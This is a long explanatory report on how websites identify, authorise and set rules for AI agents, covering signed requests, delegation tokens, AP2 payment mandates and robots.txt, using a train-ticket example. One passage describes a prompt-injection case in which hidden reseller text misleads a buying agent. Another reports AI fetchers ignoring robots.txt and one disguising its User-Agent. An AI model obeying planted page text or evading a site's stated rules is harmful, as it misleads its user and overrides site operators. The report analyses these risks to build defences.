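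OpenAI could neither notice nor stop this, because the company never fetched OpenAI's directory. The trick fails if the company searches only the keys it obtained from OpenAI's address, because the attacker's key is not among them.

Minutes of the working group's November 2025 meeting record a related problem raised by Jonathan Hoyland, that anyone can publish someone else's public key at their own address (IETF, 2025). They could not sign with it, but a careless site might credit them with the real owner's requests. The current draft makes this harder by requiring every request to include the Signature-Agent address in the signed text, so nobody can substitute another address without breaking the signature. Meunier and Major also recommend that operators sign the directory with each key in it, which someone who had only copied a public key could not do.

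### What someone could do with a copied signature

The signature in the draft's example is valid for 11,111 seconds, or just over three hours and five minutes. It covers only the host and the Signature-Agent address. HTTPS hides the headers from eavesdroppers, but a copy of them could still leak from a log or an intermediary.

Anyone with a copy of the three headers could attach them to a different request to the same host. For example, they could run thousands of fare searches that would all pass as the operator's until the signature expired. They could not spend the user's money with the signature alone, because it does not log anyone in.

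An agent can limit the damage by signing more of the request, such as the method, which is GET for fetching a page and usually POST for submitting a form.

| Parts the agent signs | Requests for which a copy would still work |
|---|---|
| Host | Anything on that host |
| Host and method | Any page on that host, with the same method |
| Host, method and path | The same page and method, with any search terms or form contents |
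| Host, method, path and search terms | The same search, with any form contents |
| All of these and a fingerprint of the form's contents | The same request again |

If the agent signs the method and path, someone who copies a signed timetable request can't reuse its signature at the checkout. They could still reuse it to search for other routes, because the path leaves out the query, the part of a web address where search pages often put the stations and date. Signing @target-uri covers the query, but the signature then fails verification if an intermediary reorders the search terms. Signing the terms individually avoids this.

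An order for a ticket is usually in the body of a POST request, which none of these parts cover. To protect the body, the agent has to add a Content-Digest header containing a hash of it, and sign that header too. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests are GETs, and requiring it would force agents to hold each upload in memory before sending it. An agent that buys things should still do it, because otherwise its signature on an order for one ticket would remain valid if the order were changed to forty.

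Even then, someone could resend the identical request until its signature expired. A site can refuse repeats if the agent includes a nonce, a random value used only once, but all the site's servers must then share a record of the nonces they have received. The draft lets each site decide whether to do this. It recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours, which is far longer than a typical page load takes. Very short lifetimes can make a site reject valid requests, because its clock and the agent's may differ.

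ChatGPT's agent has used a stricter signature than the one in the draft's example. In August 2025 the software developer Simon Willison examined a request from the agent and found that its signature covered the host, method and path, included a nonce and expired after one hour.

Developers who copy examples may get much weaker protection. Some of the draft's test signatures expire a century after they are created, and Meunier and Major warn against imitating them. RFC 9421 also prints private keys for testing. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, a guide to checking such directories, warns operators not to publish the matching public keys as their own, because anyone could then forge their signatures.

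### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that those parts of the request were signed by someone who has the private key for a public key published at the named address. When the keys are in the standard location, the site also knows which domain the keys belong to. The rail company can conclude that a request signed under Google's address came from someone who holds Google's key.

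A site that checks a signature can tell that today's visitor is the same party that behaved well last month, even if the operator has since replaced its keys, because the address stays the same. The site cannot conclude that the operator is honest. Anyone can buy a domain, publish a key and start signing, and an operator with a bad record can move to a new address. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

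The signature doesn't identify the user either. The draft warns that a key tied to one person would let sites track that person, and suggests using keys that represent a company or a role instead. If every copy of the ticket agent signs with the same key, the operator could tell them apart by putting each running copy's identifier in an extra header and having the agent sign that header too.

A signature also does not show that the agent has permission to act. Meunier and Major give the example of Alice, whose agent fetches a page through a remote browser that another company runs. The agent signs the request, and the browser adds its own signature over the agent's. The site can then verify that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature on it, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act on its behalf. Proving that Alice approved a purchase requires an additional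 mechanism, which some payment schemes build on these signatures.

All of this assumes the private key is still secret. If someone steals it, the operator can remove the public key from its directory, but sites will continue to accept signatures made with the stolen key until their stored copies of the public key expire. With the one-day storage time in the draft's example, the thief could keep using the key for up to a day after its removal. The protocol gives the operator no way to warn sites sooner.

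### Signature agent cards

A key directory contains keys but very little about their owner. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a second file, the signature agent card, in which an operator can describe its agent. The sample card includes a name, a support address, the agent's usual User-Agent string, the robots.txt instructions it follows and the rate of requests a site should expect. It also states whether the client is a crawler or a fetcher that responds to users.

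If a rail company's site were receiving the same failed search every second, the support address would probably be the most useful field on the agent's card. The field that classes an agent as a crawler or a fetcher is less helpful, because it has no separate option for agents that buy things. Almost every field is optional and operators fill in their own cards, so a site still has to compare the claims with the agent's behaviour.

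Guerreiro and colleagues also define a registry as a list of card addresses. A company, trade group or volunteer could publish one, and a site could choose which to use.

### Who signs and who verifies

Signing has spread since the AI Agent Index found only one agent that signed its requests, but it is still far from universal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the browser signs its requests and that Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel verify them automatically. Verification does not guarantee entry, and OpenAI tells site owners who use Akamai, Cloudflare or HUMAN to set a rule that allows the browser. Vercel's customers don't need to change anything.

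Google signs only some of the requests from Google-Agent, so a rail company that refused every unsigned request under that name would turn away some genuine ones. Google calls its use of the protocol experimental and tells sites to keep checking IP addresses and User-Agent strings as well.

The two companies also document different formats for the Signature-Agent address. OpenAI gives it as plain text in quotation marks, as early drafts did, while Google puts a label before it, as the September draft requires. Sites may accept the older form but don't have to, so a verifier that accepts only the newer form could fail to recognise ChatGPT.

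A site can also check signatures itself. SeatGeek, which sells event tickets, built its own verifier for ChatGPT's signatures. Its engineers warn of small mistakes that make genuine signatures fail, such as including search terms in the path or assuming that the signed parts always come in the same order. They found their errors by running real requests through Cloudflare's software and comparing the results. A large rail company could also build its own verifier, but a small one would probably leave the checking to the network that carries its traffic.

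Agents on users' own computers are a harder case. At the July 2025 meeting, Major asked how Vercel would treat a browser that an AI drives. Vercel's Casey Gowrie was not sure, but thought that agents in data centres should probably be verifiable and that browser-based ones resembled today's traffic. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, said that an agent on a laptop was outside the initial charter. An operator that put its private key in software on millions of laptops could also hardly keep it secret.

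### A standard behind schedule

Companies adopted Web Bot Auth before the IETF had finished standardizing it. The IETF chartered the working group on 23 October 2025, according to its *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page. The group was due to send the IETF's approving committee standards for signing requests and for describing bots by 30 April 2026, and operational guidance by 31 August. At the start of September, the page listed no documents for any of the three milestones.

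The group adopted Meunier and Major's proposal as its own draft on 1 September, according to the document history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). That was four months after the group was due to submit a finished standard. The September version will expire on 5 March 2027 unless the group replaces it sooner. Operators that sign requests now will probably have to change their software again.

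### The gatekeeper objection

An operator can sign requests without registering with anyone, but it may need a large network's approval before many sites let its agent in. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines a "signed agent" as one that end users generally direct, that follows Cloudflare's policy, and whose signatures Cloudflare validates. Operators submit their bots for review, and Cloudflare removes bots from a global allowlist if they break its requirements. One version of its documentation refers rejected operators to support for the reason, while another, Cloudflare's *signed agents*, refers them to the dashboard.

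Other companies keep their own lists. In *Web Bot Auth Implementation*, Fingerprint promises not to flag registered bots as malicious. A new operator might have to satisfy several such companies before its signature became very useful. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, supports signing every request but argues that the design makes Cloudflare both the arbiter and the entry point.

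People involved in the project recognised this danger from the start. At the July 2025 meeting, Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare said that cryptographic trust should not add a central choke point. Attendees then voted 120 to 1 that the IETF was the right place for the work. An early *DRAFT Charter* stated that the architecture should introduce no new choke points around bot identity. The approved charter is weaker and commits the group only to "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks".

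By November participants disagreed so much that the chairs skipped the detailed technical sessions to revisit the purpose of the work. Daniel Gillmor feared that it would mainly create a fast lane for well-resourced providers. Alissa Cooper expected commercial operators to manage and was more concerned about independent ones with little money. Cooper also doubted that a bot's identity was a good guide to its behaviour. Nottingham acknowledged that established bots could gain an advantage as they built up reputations.

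Gillmor also described a consumer organisation whose bot checks what price an anonymous person would see. If the rail company could recognise the bot, it could show the bot lower fares than it showed the public. The bot could leave its requests unsigned. Meunier and Major write that their protocol gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently, but each site decides how to treat them, so leaving requests unsigned would help the bot only where sites still admitted unidentified clients.

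Supporters can reply that the present methods favour large operators even more. Few small operators can afford a block of IP addresses, while anyone with a domain can publish a key. Meunier told the November meeting that fair access for bots was one of the aims. SeatGeek's verifier shows that a site can do without an intermediary's approval list, and Vercel says it verifies bots and lets its customers decide which to admit. These are good reasons to think the protocol does not need a gatekeeper, but a network could still become one, because its default settings apply to every customer who doesn't change them.

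*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way to stop sites from singling out individual bots. An operator first registers with an anchor, an organisation that checks whether the bot meets a stated policy and issues it an endorsement. On its first visit to a site, the bot uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it has a valid endorsement without revealing which one. The site then gives the bot a credential with a usage limit for later visits. The site learns which anchor approved the bot and can enforce the limit, but the credential does not reveal the operator or link one visit to another. The price-checking bot would look to the rail company like any other bot from the same anchor.

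This design could still produce gatekeepers. Bots would find it easiest to deal with only a few anchors, and Rescorla and Barnes note that a large network could run its own anchor and refuse some bots. They also warn that their proposal has not yet had significant security analysis. The working group gave the proposal 40 minutes on its July 2026 agenda (IETF, 2026), the same as the signing draft.

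Under this proposal, sites also could not use the credentials to keep lists of allowed and blocked bots or to audit a particular bot's behaviour, since both depend on knowing which bot is visiting. If an anonymous ticket agent bought forty tickets by mistake, the rail company could cut it off when it reached its limit, but could not use the credential to block the operator or find out whom to call.

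## Proving that an agent may act and pay for its user

A valid signature can show the rail company which operator's key signed a request, but not that anyone asked for a ticket. Before selling one, the company may want proof of which AI agent is making the request, which person it acts for, and what that person has permitted it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) calls this proof "authenticated delegation".

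Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. The company could know that it is dealing with Google's agent and that the agent works for a particular railcard holder, but still not know whether the agent may spend €75.

### The trouble with sharing a password

The quickest way to let an agent buy a ticket is to give it the password to the user's rail account. The rail company can then see whose account is in use, but it can't tell that an agent is using it or that the owner agreed, and a thief with the password would look the same. The agent can also do anything the user can do in the account, such as buying forty tickets or changing the email address. To stop the agent, the user has to change the password, which also shuts out every other program that relies on it.

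*Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common pattern that leaves nobody clearly accountable. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user's identity. This is harder for consumer services, because a company has little control over its customers' agents and may struggle to tell them from the customers. A browser agent in a logged-in account is just as hard to tell from the customer, even though it never learns the password. That problem is part of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity.

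A user could put a card number in the agent's instructions and add "spend less than €60", but South and colleagues point out that this limit depends on the model behaving reliably and resisting attacks. They would rather have the booking service store the card and enforce the limit itself.

### Limited tokens with OAuth

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving one service limited access to an account at another. A calendar app can use it to read a traveller's itinerary from an airline, for example. If the rail company supported it for agents, it would work roughly like this:

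1. The operator registers its software with the rail company.
2. The agent sends the user to the rail company's own login page.
3. The user logs in there and approves a list of permissions, such as viewing fares and buying tickets. The agent never receives the password.
4. The company issues an access token, a string that stands for those permissions.
5. The agent attaches the token to its requests, and the company refuses anything the permissions don't cover.
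6. The token expires after a set time, or the user cancels it without touching the password.

The company now knows whose account the agent is allowed to use and some of what the agent is allowed to do there. It knows less about which agent it is dealing with, because every copy of the operator's software might share one registration.

Permissions are often too broad; permission to "buy tickets" would cover forty first-class seats. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows much narrower grants, which could include a price limit. Anyone who obtains an ordinary token can also use it, and NIST warns that people leave tokens unprotected in logs and configuration files. Another extension, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, ties a token to a secret key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens. According to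 *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), the guidelines cover how US agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens.

### Three tokens for one agent

South and colleagues build their proposal on OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that lets a site accept a login from another company, called the identity provider. They keep the existing token for the user and add two more.

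| Token | What it contains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Facts about the user, signed by the identity provider | Whose agent is this? |
| Agent-ID token | An identifier and, optionally, the agent's abilities, limits and documentation | Which agent is this? |
| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, the limits and an expiry time, signed by the user | What may it do? |

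The user logs in to the identity provider, registers the agent there and signs the delegation token. The agent then presents its tokens to the rail company, which verifies them through the provider. The company doesn't need to know the operator beforehand, as long as it trusts the provider.

Writing the limits is harder than signing them. South and colleagues argue that plain language is too ambiguous to be the only safeguard, since a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different settings. They propose that a language model translate the user's instructions into fixed rules, that the user check the rules, and that ordinary software enforce them. This works best for limits on which resources the agent can access. A rule can easily keep the agent away from the page of saved cards, but "choose a sensible connection" is difficult to turn into a rule. The proposal depends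 heavily on how reliably a model would do the translation, which South and colleagues leave for later work.

The agent could instead ask the user for approval before each risky step. NIST and South et al. both warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them.

The design also poses a privacy risk, because an identity provider that verifies every token could learn which sites the agent visits. South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials as an alternative. These are signed statements from which the user can reveal only the necessary parts, though renewing and revoking them would take extra work. They also suggest that the delegation token could summarise the agent's goal so a site can guide it to the right page. That might help an agent looking for a timetable, but sharing the summary would be unwise if it included the most the user will pay.

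### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

A payment involves more parties than a login, and each needs different facts. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, gives each party the facts it needs. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised. The first version had intent, cart and payment mandates, and many guides still use those names. Version 0.2, which the payments company Eco dates to April 2026, has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate for how it may pay. An open mandate of either kind sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, while a closed one approves one particular purchase.

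AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the steps for a purchase while the user is away. For the train ticket they would be:

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate with the user's limits.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved, shows both to the user. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. Both contain the agent's public key, so nobody else can use them.
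3. The agent finds a train, and the rail company signs a checkout that lists the ticket and its price.
4. The agent signs a closed version of each mandate. Both include a hash of the rail company's checkout, which ties the payment to that ticket.
5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to a credential provider, such as the user's digital wallet. The provider checks the limits and returns a payment token for this purchase.
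6. The agent gives the rail company the token and the two Checkout Mandates. The company checks that the user allowed this ticket and starts the payment.
7. The company's payment processor checks the Payment Mandates and signs a receipt for the payment. The rail company signs another for the order.

If the user is available, the trusted surface shows the exact ticket and price, and the user approves the closed mandates directly. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout could often be used instead. For example, the agent can send the user to the rail company's payment page.

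The phrase "signed by the user" can describe two arrangements. In the first, the user has a digital credential from an issuer that the rail company trusts and signs with their own key. In the second, the operator signs with its key after the user has approved. The second is easier to set up, but the rail company must then rely on the operator's claim that the user saw the mandate. AP2 also allows one company to supply the agent, the trusted surface and the wallet, which would leave little independent evidence if that company were at fault.

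The user's bank may receive the Payment Mandate through the card network. The bank would then see the payee, the amount and the card. It would also see that an agent was involved if the payment message includes that information. It would not see which train ticket the user bought, because the Payment Mandate identifies the order only by its hash.

The rail company doesn't need to see the €60 limit, which is in the open Payment Mandate. But the payment token may contain that mandate, and the token passes through the rail company on its way to the processor. The limit stays private only if the company can't read the token. A company that processes its own payments would see the limit anyway.

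### One ticket under €60

Suppose the user also wants the agent to buy the Lyon-to-Paris ticket by Thursday night. AP2 can express most of the user's conditions.

| The user's condition | Limit in AP2 | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Less than €60 | Amount range with a maximum of 5,999 cents | Credential provider and payment processor |
| One ticket | Quantity of 1 | Rail company |
| Friday morning, Lyon to Paris | A list of acceptable product codes | Rail company |
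| Buy by Thursday night | Latest payment date | Credential provider and payment processor |
| Only from the rail company | Allowed merchants and allowed payees | Rail company and credential provider |

AP2 handles the third row least well because it has no standard limit for a route or a travel date, and the payment date controls only when the money moves. The agent has to look up the codes for suitable trains and list them, which works if the rail company gives each train its own code. AP2 lets others define new kinds of limit, so the rail industry could add one for journeys. If the company can't tell whether an order fits the mandate, it can return an error that brings the user back to confirm.

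The documentation defines the maximum purchase amount in cents, but one of its examples gives it as 100.50. A developer who followed that example and wrote 60.00 could end up authorising a purchase of up to 60 cents.

The mandates should expire as soon as the task allows. Those in the documentation's examples last an hour, but an agent waiting several days for a cheaper fare needs a mandate that lasts that long. Under AP2, the agent should let its user manage active mandates, but the specification doesn't cover managing them in a separate wallet.

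### Settling a dispute

If the agent buys a ticket for Saturday, two records can resolve most of the dispute. The rail company's signed checkout shows what it sold, and the open Checkout Mandate shows which trains the user had approved. If the Saturday train is not among them, the company should have refused the order. If it is, the agent drafted the mandate badly and the user approved it anyway, so the records support the rail company's case and the user's complaint is against the agent's operator.

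To trace a €75 charge, the user would first check the open Payment Mandate, which sets a maximum of €59.99. If the closed mandate is for €75, the agent exceeded its authority and the credential provider should have stopped it. If the closed mandate is for €55, the mistake happened later. The signed payment receipt can't prove this alone, because it has no amount field and only refers to the closed mandate, so the user would also need the bank's record of the charge.

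The mandates are least useful when text on a page has misled the agent. For example, a reseller might hide a sentence on its website telling agents that all the cheap fares are gone. An agent that reads it might then pay the rail company €58 for a ticket, even though a suitable one is available for €35. Every signature would be valid, and the purchase would be within every limit.

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent such attacks, called prompt injection, and treats every language model as a potential attacker. Its limits cap the user's loss, here at €59.99. But the mandates don't record what the agent read, so evidence of that would have to come from the operator's logs or a copy of the reseller's page.

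An agent could also buy two tickets with the same open mandates. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting them again until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed, and calls for ordinary software to enforce this so that a misled model can't bypass it. Credential providers and processors may reject the second attempt, but the specification doesn't require them to. This matters most when copies of the agent go to different resellers.

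When the user complains to the bank about the wrong train, the bank may lack the most important record, the Checkout Mandate. The agent and the rail company have it, but AP2 doesn't yet provide an automatic way to request it. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, has released a draft framework for payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the parties to a card payment find out what the consumer had authorised.

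Even a complete set of records doesn't determine who pays in a dispute. AP2 describes how to verify the evidence, but resolving disputes is outside its scope.

### Visa, Mastercard, and OpenAI with Stripe

AP2 limits what an agent can do but doesn't establish that the agent is trustworthy, so the rail company has to decide separately which agents it will deal with. The two large card networks start by deciding which agents to accept. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, Visa approves agents, which then sign their web requests much as they do under Web Bot Auth. A merchant checks the signature against a key that Visa lists. Mastercard Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them agent-specific tokens to use in place of the user's card number.

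The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe launched in September 2025, connects an assistant such as ChatGPT to a merchant's checkout. The payment company issues a token that works only for one merchant, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The merchant relies on the assistant's operator to assure it that the user approved the order.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the agent | Who bears a disputed charge |
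|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Nobody, though a credential issuer or the operator vouches for the user's approval | AP2 leaves this to the payment networks |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Visa's dispute rules decide |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Mastercard | Mastercard's dispute rules decide |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The assistant's operator | The merchant handles the dispute as the seller, and the card network's rules decide |

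In an ordinary card dispute, the customer complains to the bank that issued the card. If the bank accepts the complaint, it can take the money back through the merchant's bank. Merchants generally bear the cost of online fraud, but the issuing bank usually bears it if the cardholder passed an extra check such as 3-D Secure.

Card dispute rules don't suit agents well, because they mostly cover purchases the customer never approved or goods that were not as described. The user who wanted a Friday ticket and got a Saturday one did approve a purchase, and the rail company delivered what it sold. A signed list of acceptable trains would help much more than a scheme that vouches for the agent, since nobody doubts which agent bought the ticket. If the list was wrong, it would often be fairest for the agent's operator to pay, but the operator is neither the cardholder nor the merchant and so has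 no obvious place in the process.

Merchants may have to support several schemes. PYMNTS expects no single protocol to win (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026). In September, Ant International, Visa and Mastercard were working to make their protocols compatible (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). Meta, Sierra, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others are developing another standard, for how personal agents deal with businesses (PYMNTS, *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses*, 2026).

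People are already buying through agents. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, writes that Visa announced live transactions by agents in July. Birch also reports Meta's figures for its Muse agent, which had 10 million US downloads in 40 days. Meta said shopping was the agent's most common use and purchases averaged more than $200. These figures are better evidence of demand for buying agents than of support for any protocol, because they don't separate purchases made with a signed mandate from those made through an ordinary checkout.

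### Standards for agent authority

Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, and two FIDO working groups are continuing the specification. Andrew Shikiar, who runs FIDO, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it remains unresolved who is behind an agent's transaction and how anyone could confirm it. He wants others to be able to verify the user's authorisation and its limits cryptographically.

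The EU's digital identity wallets could supply the user's side of that proof. McConvey (2026) reports in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* that FIDO and the European project WE BUILD see the wallets as a foundation for trust in AI agents that make purchases. A French user might then approve the ticket mandate in the same app that holds their official identity. The rail company would need to trust the wallet's issuer but would not need a separate relationship with every operator.

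NIST's work is at an earlier stage. On 5 February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The description of a talk on 10 November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), reports that the proposal drew more than 600 formal responses and still calls the project "planned". NIST has meanwhile started a series of posts on the subject. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October.

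The project may help employers more than it helps the rail company. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* says the project focuses on agents in enterprise settings, where one organisation can issue an agent's credentials, set its permissions and withdraw both. A rail company selling to the public cannot do any of this with its customers' agents.

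## Reading and following a site's stated rules

A signed mandate can show that the user wants a ticket for less than €60, but the rail company also has rules about how visitors may use its website. The company may not want programs to search fares all night, for example, or hold seats they are unlikely to buy. An agent can follow these rules only if it can find and read them. The oldest way to publish rules for programs is robots.txt, and most newer proposals extend or imitate it.

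### From a 1994 convention to RFC 9309

Martijn Koster came up with robots.txt in 1994 after automated clients overwhelmed his website. According to *The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, search engines and other crawler operators adopted it, and it served as an informal standard for more than 20 years. In 2022 it became a proposed internet standard, the IETF's *RFC 9309*.

The file consists of groups. Each group begins with one or more User-agent lines that name clients, followed by Allow and Disallow lines that list paths. A crawler applies the file like this:

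1. It fetches the file from the address /robots.txt on the site.
2. It looks for groups that contain its own name. If it finds several, it combines their rules.
3. If no group names it, it uses the group marked with an asterisk. If there is no such group, it may fetch everything.
4. It compares the path of each page it wants with the rules in its group. The rule with the longest matching path wins, whatever order the rules are in, and Allow wins a tie.

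If a crawler requests a site's robots.txt file and receives a 404 (file not found) or any other code in the 400s, it may fetch anything on the site. If it receives a code in the 500s, which indicates a server error, it must assume that the whole site is off limits. Crawlers should not normally rely on a stored copy of the file for more than 24 hours.

The standard states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". A Disallow line cannot stop anyone from opening a page, and because the file is public, anyone can read the line and learn where the page is. The rail company would need a login to keep visitors out of its staff pages.

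### A file for the rail company

Suppose the rail company publishes this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /booking/
Allow: /booking/help

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: ChatGPT-User
User-agent: Claude-User
Disallow: /booking/pay
```

GPTBot is a crawler that collects pages OpenAI may use for training. ChatGPT-User and Claude-User are the user-triggered fetchers for ChatGPT and Claude. If every client obeyed the file, they could fetch the following:

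| Client | /timetable | /booking/help | /booking/seats | /booking/pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Googlebot, a search crawler | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GPTBot, a training crawler | No | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT-User and Claude-User, user-triggered fetchers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A browser agent with no group of its own | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Googlebot has no group of its own, so it follows the group marked with an asterisk. Two rules in that group match the help page. The Allow rule takes precedence because its path is longer (13 characters, versus 9 for the Disallow rule), so Googlebot may fetch the page.

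Claude-User may open the seat page even though the asterisk group forbids it, because a client with its own group ignores the asterisk group. A company that adds a group to keep one fetcher away from the payment page may therefore accidentally open the rest of /booking/ to that fetcher. To avoid this, the company has to repeat the general rules in the new group.

Blocking GPTBot does not keep the timetable out of ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a separate crawler, OAI-SearchBot, for ChatGPT's search answers, and the asterisk group allows it to read the timetable.

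The last row of the table is the least certain. RFC 9309 describes a browser as a client that displays web pages and crawlers as automated clients, and a browser agent fits both descriptions. If it counts as a crawler, the file bars it from the seat page and it can't buy the ticket, but the file doesn't apply to it if it counts as a browser.

The company can't always settle the matter by naming the agent in robots.txt. The ChatGPT agent whose request Willison logged in August 2025 sent an ordinary Chrome User-Agent string, which gave the company no distinct name to list. Google-Agent has a name, but it belongs to a class of fetchers that generally ignore robots.txt. Anthropic says its crawlers and fetchers follow the file, but it covers Claude-Agent, its name for the browsers it hosts for Claude's tasks, on a separate page.

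### Whether the rules cover a fetch that a user starts

OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because users initiate its visits. An earlier version of the documentation applied the rules to all three of OpenAI's user agents, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Perplexity says its fetcher generally ignores robots.txt, also because users initiate the visits.

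Anthropic makes no such exemption. If a site disallows Claude-User, Claude can't retrieve its pages to answer a user's question. In a small test in May 2025, Willison found that Claude-User appeared to obey the file.

One argument for the exemption is that robots.txt was meant to deal with crawlers, which RFC 9309 says can inconvenience sites by visiting every page. An assistant that opens one timetable for one traveller adds about as much load as the traveller would. Bandara and colleagues argue that an agent acting for a person should inherit that person's right of access, and that sites should limit its speed instead of blocking it. Google Read Aloud, one of Google's exempt fetchers, reads pages aloud when a user asks. If it had to obey robots.txt, a rail company that disallowed all programs would also stop people who struggle to read from hearing the timetable.

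Opponents of the exemption can also cite RFC 9309, which defines crawlers as automated clients and gives search engines only as an example. A fetcher fits that definition. The user often hasn't chosen the page. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a train before nine may not name a website, in which case the software picks one. Chen and colleagues found that some assistants also keep the page to answer other people's questions.

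A Disallow line that names ChatGPT-User is also hard to misunderstand. If OpenAI disregards it, the rail company has to block the requests at its server. *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (Fox, 2026) advises sites to do this with most user-triggered fetchers.

Each side is right about some fetches. Google's NotebookLM fetcher requests only the addresses that users give it as sources, which is very close to typing an address into a browser. An assistant that searches for pages, selects some and stores them does much of a crawler's work. A distinction based on who chose the page would therefore make more sense than one based on who started the request, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic uses it. OpenAI's wording, "may not", also leaves sites unsure whether ChatGPT-User will follow their rules on a given visit.

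### How often AI clients comply

The best evidence comes from an experiment in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, a paper at the 2025 ACM Internet Measurement Conference. Kim, Bock and colleagues changed the robots.txt rules on their own institution's websites, which let them compare how bots behaved under different rules. They studied 40 days of logs, covering 130 bots that identified themselves and many that did not. Bots complied less often as the rules became stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all. However, a single institution's websites may attract a different mix of bots from those of a shop or a railway.

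TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies for access, has more recent figures from a wider range of sites. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* reports TollBit's results for the first half of 2026. On European sites, about 15 percent of the AI page-fetchers that TollBit identified reached addresses the site had disallowed. A few bots were responsible for most of this. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each opened disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had explicitly listed that bot.

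TollBit counts every request for a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy. Its figure for ChatGPT-User therefore includes requests covered by an exemption that OpenAI has announced. The rail company can use the figure to judge what to expect from a Disallow line, but it is not evidence that OpenAI broke a promise. Bots are also difficult to compare, because sites disallow some much more often than others. Only 9 percent of the European sites disallowed Claude-User, against 26 percent in North America, so it had fewer rules to break in Europe.

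In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), Kang, Jeong and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found widespread violations by AI bots. They also cite Cloudflare's observation that Perplexity got around robots.txt by changing its User-Agent string to pass for an ordinary user. A study that recognises bots by name would miss such visits, so the true violation rate is probably higher than the measured one.

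Search engines have a much better record. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that incentives explain the difference, because voluntary rules work when sites and the operators of visiting programs have compatible interests. A scraper built to collect as much data as possible gains little by complying. An agent that buys train tickets has more reason to comply, because the rail company can refuse to serve it.

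### What a list of paths leaves out

Robots.txt gives even a fully compliant client little guidance on how to behave, because its rules cover paths rather than actions. If travellers view and reserve seats at the same address, a rail company can't use robots.txt to allow viewing but forbid reserving. Marro and colleagues give the example of a booking assistant that may check which seats are free but must not pay without a person's approval. Robots.txt can't express that condition.

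RFC 9309 also doesn't limit how often a crawler can send requests. Some sites add a nonstandard Crawl-delay line, which gives the number of seconds to wait between requests. Anthropic supports it, but some other operators don't.

An ordinary robots.txt group also cannot limit what happens to a page after the fetch. The same copy of the timetable could go into a search index, an answer or a training set. In a video that *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reported on 22 October, Google explains that robots.txt covers crawling and not the use of content. Sites usually put rules about actions and later use in their terms of service, but they write those terms for people, and whether the terms bind an agent's user is partly a legal question.

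### agent-permissions.json

Marro and colleagues propose a second file, agent-permissions.json, that sets out what agents may do on a page. A site puts the file at a standard location, and any page can link to a different version that applies to that page instead. The file can contain three kinds of instruction.

A resource rule allows or forbids one kind of interaction with particular parts of a page, and may add conditions. It has a verb, such as "click_element", and a selector, a pattern that picks out buttons, links or other elements. In one published example, an agent may click the "Post" button at most ten times in one hour. Another forbids clicks on anything the site has marked "no-agent", and a third requires a person's confirmation before the agent follows any link.

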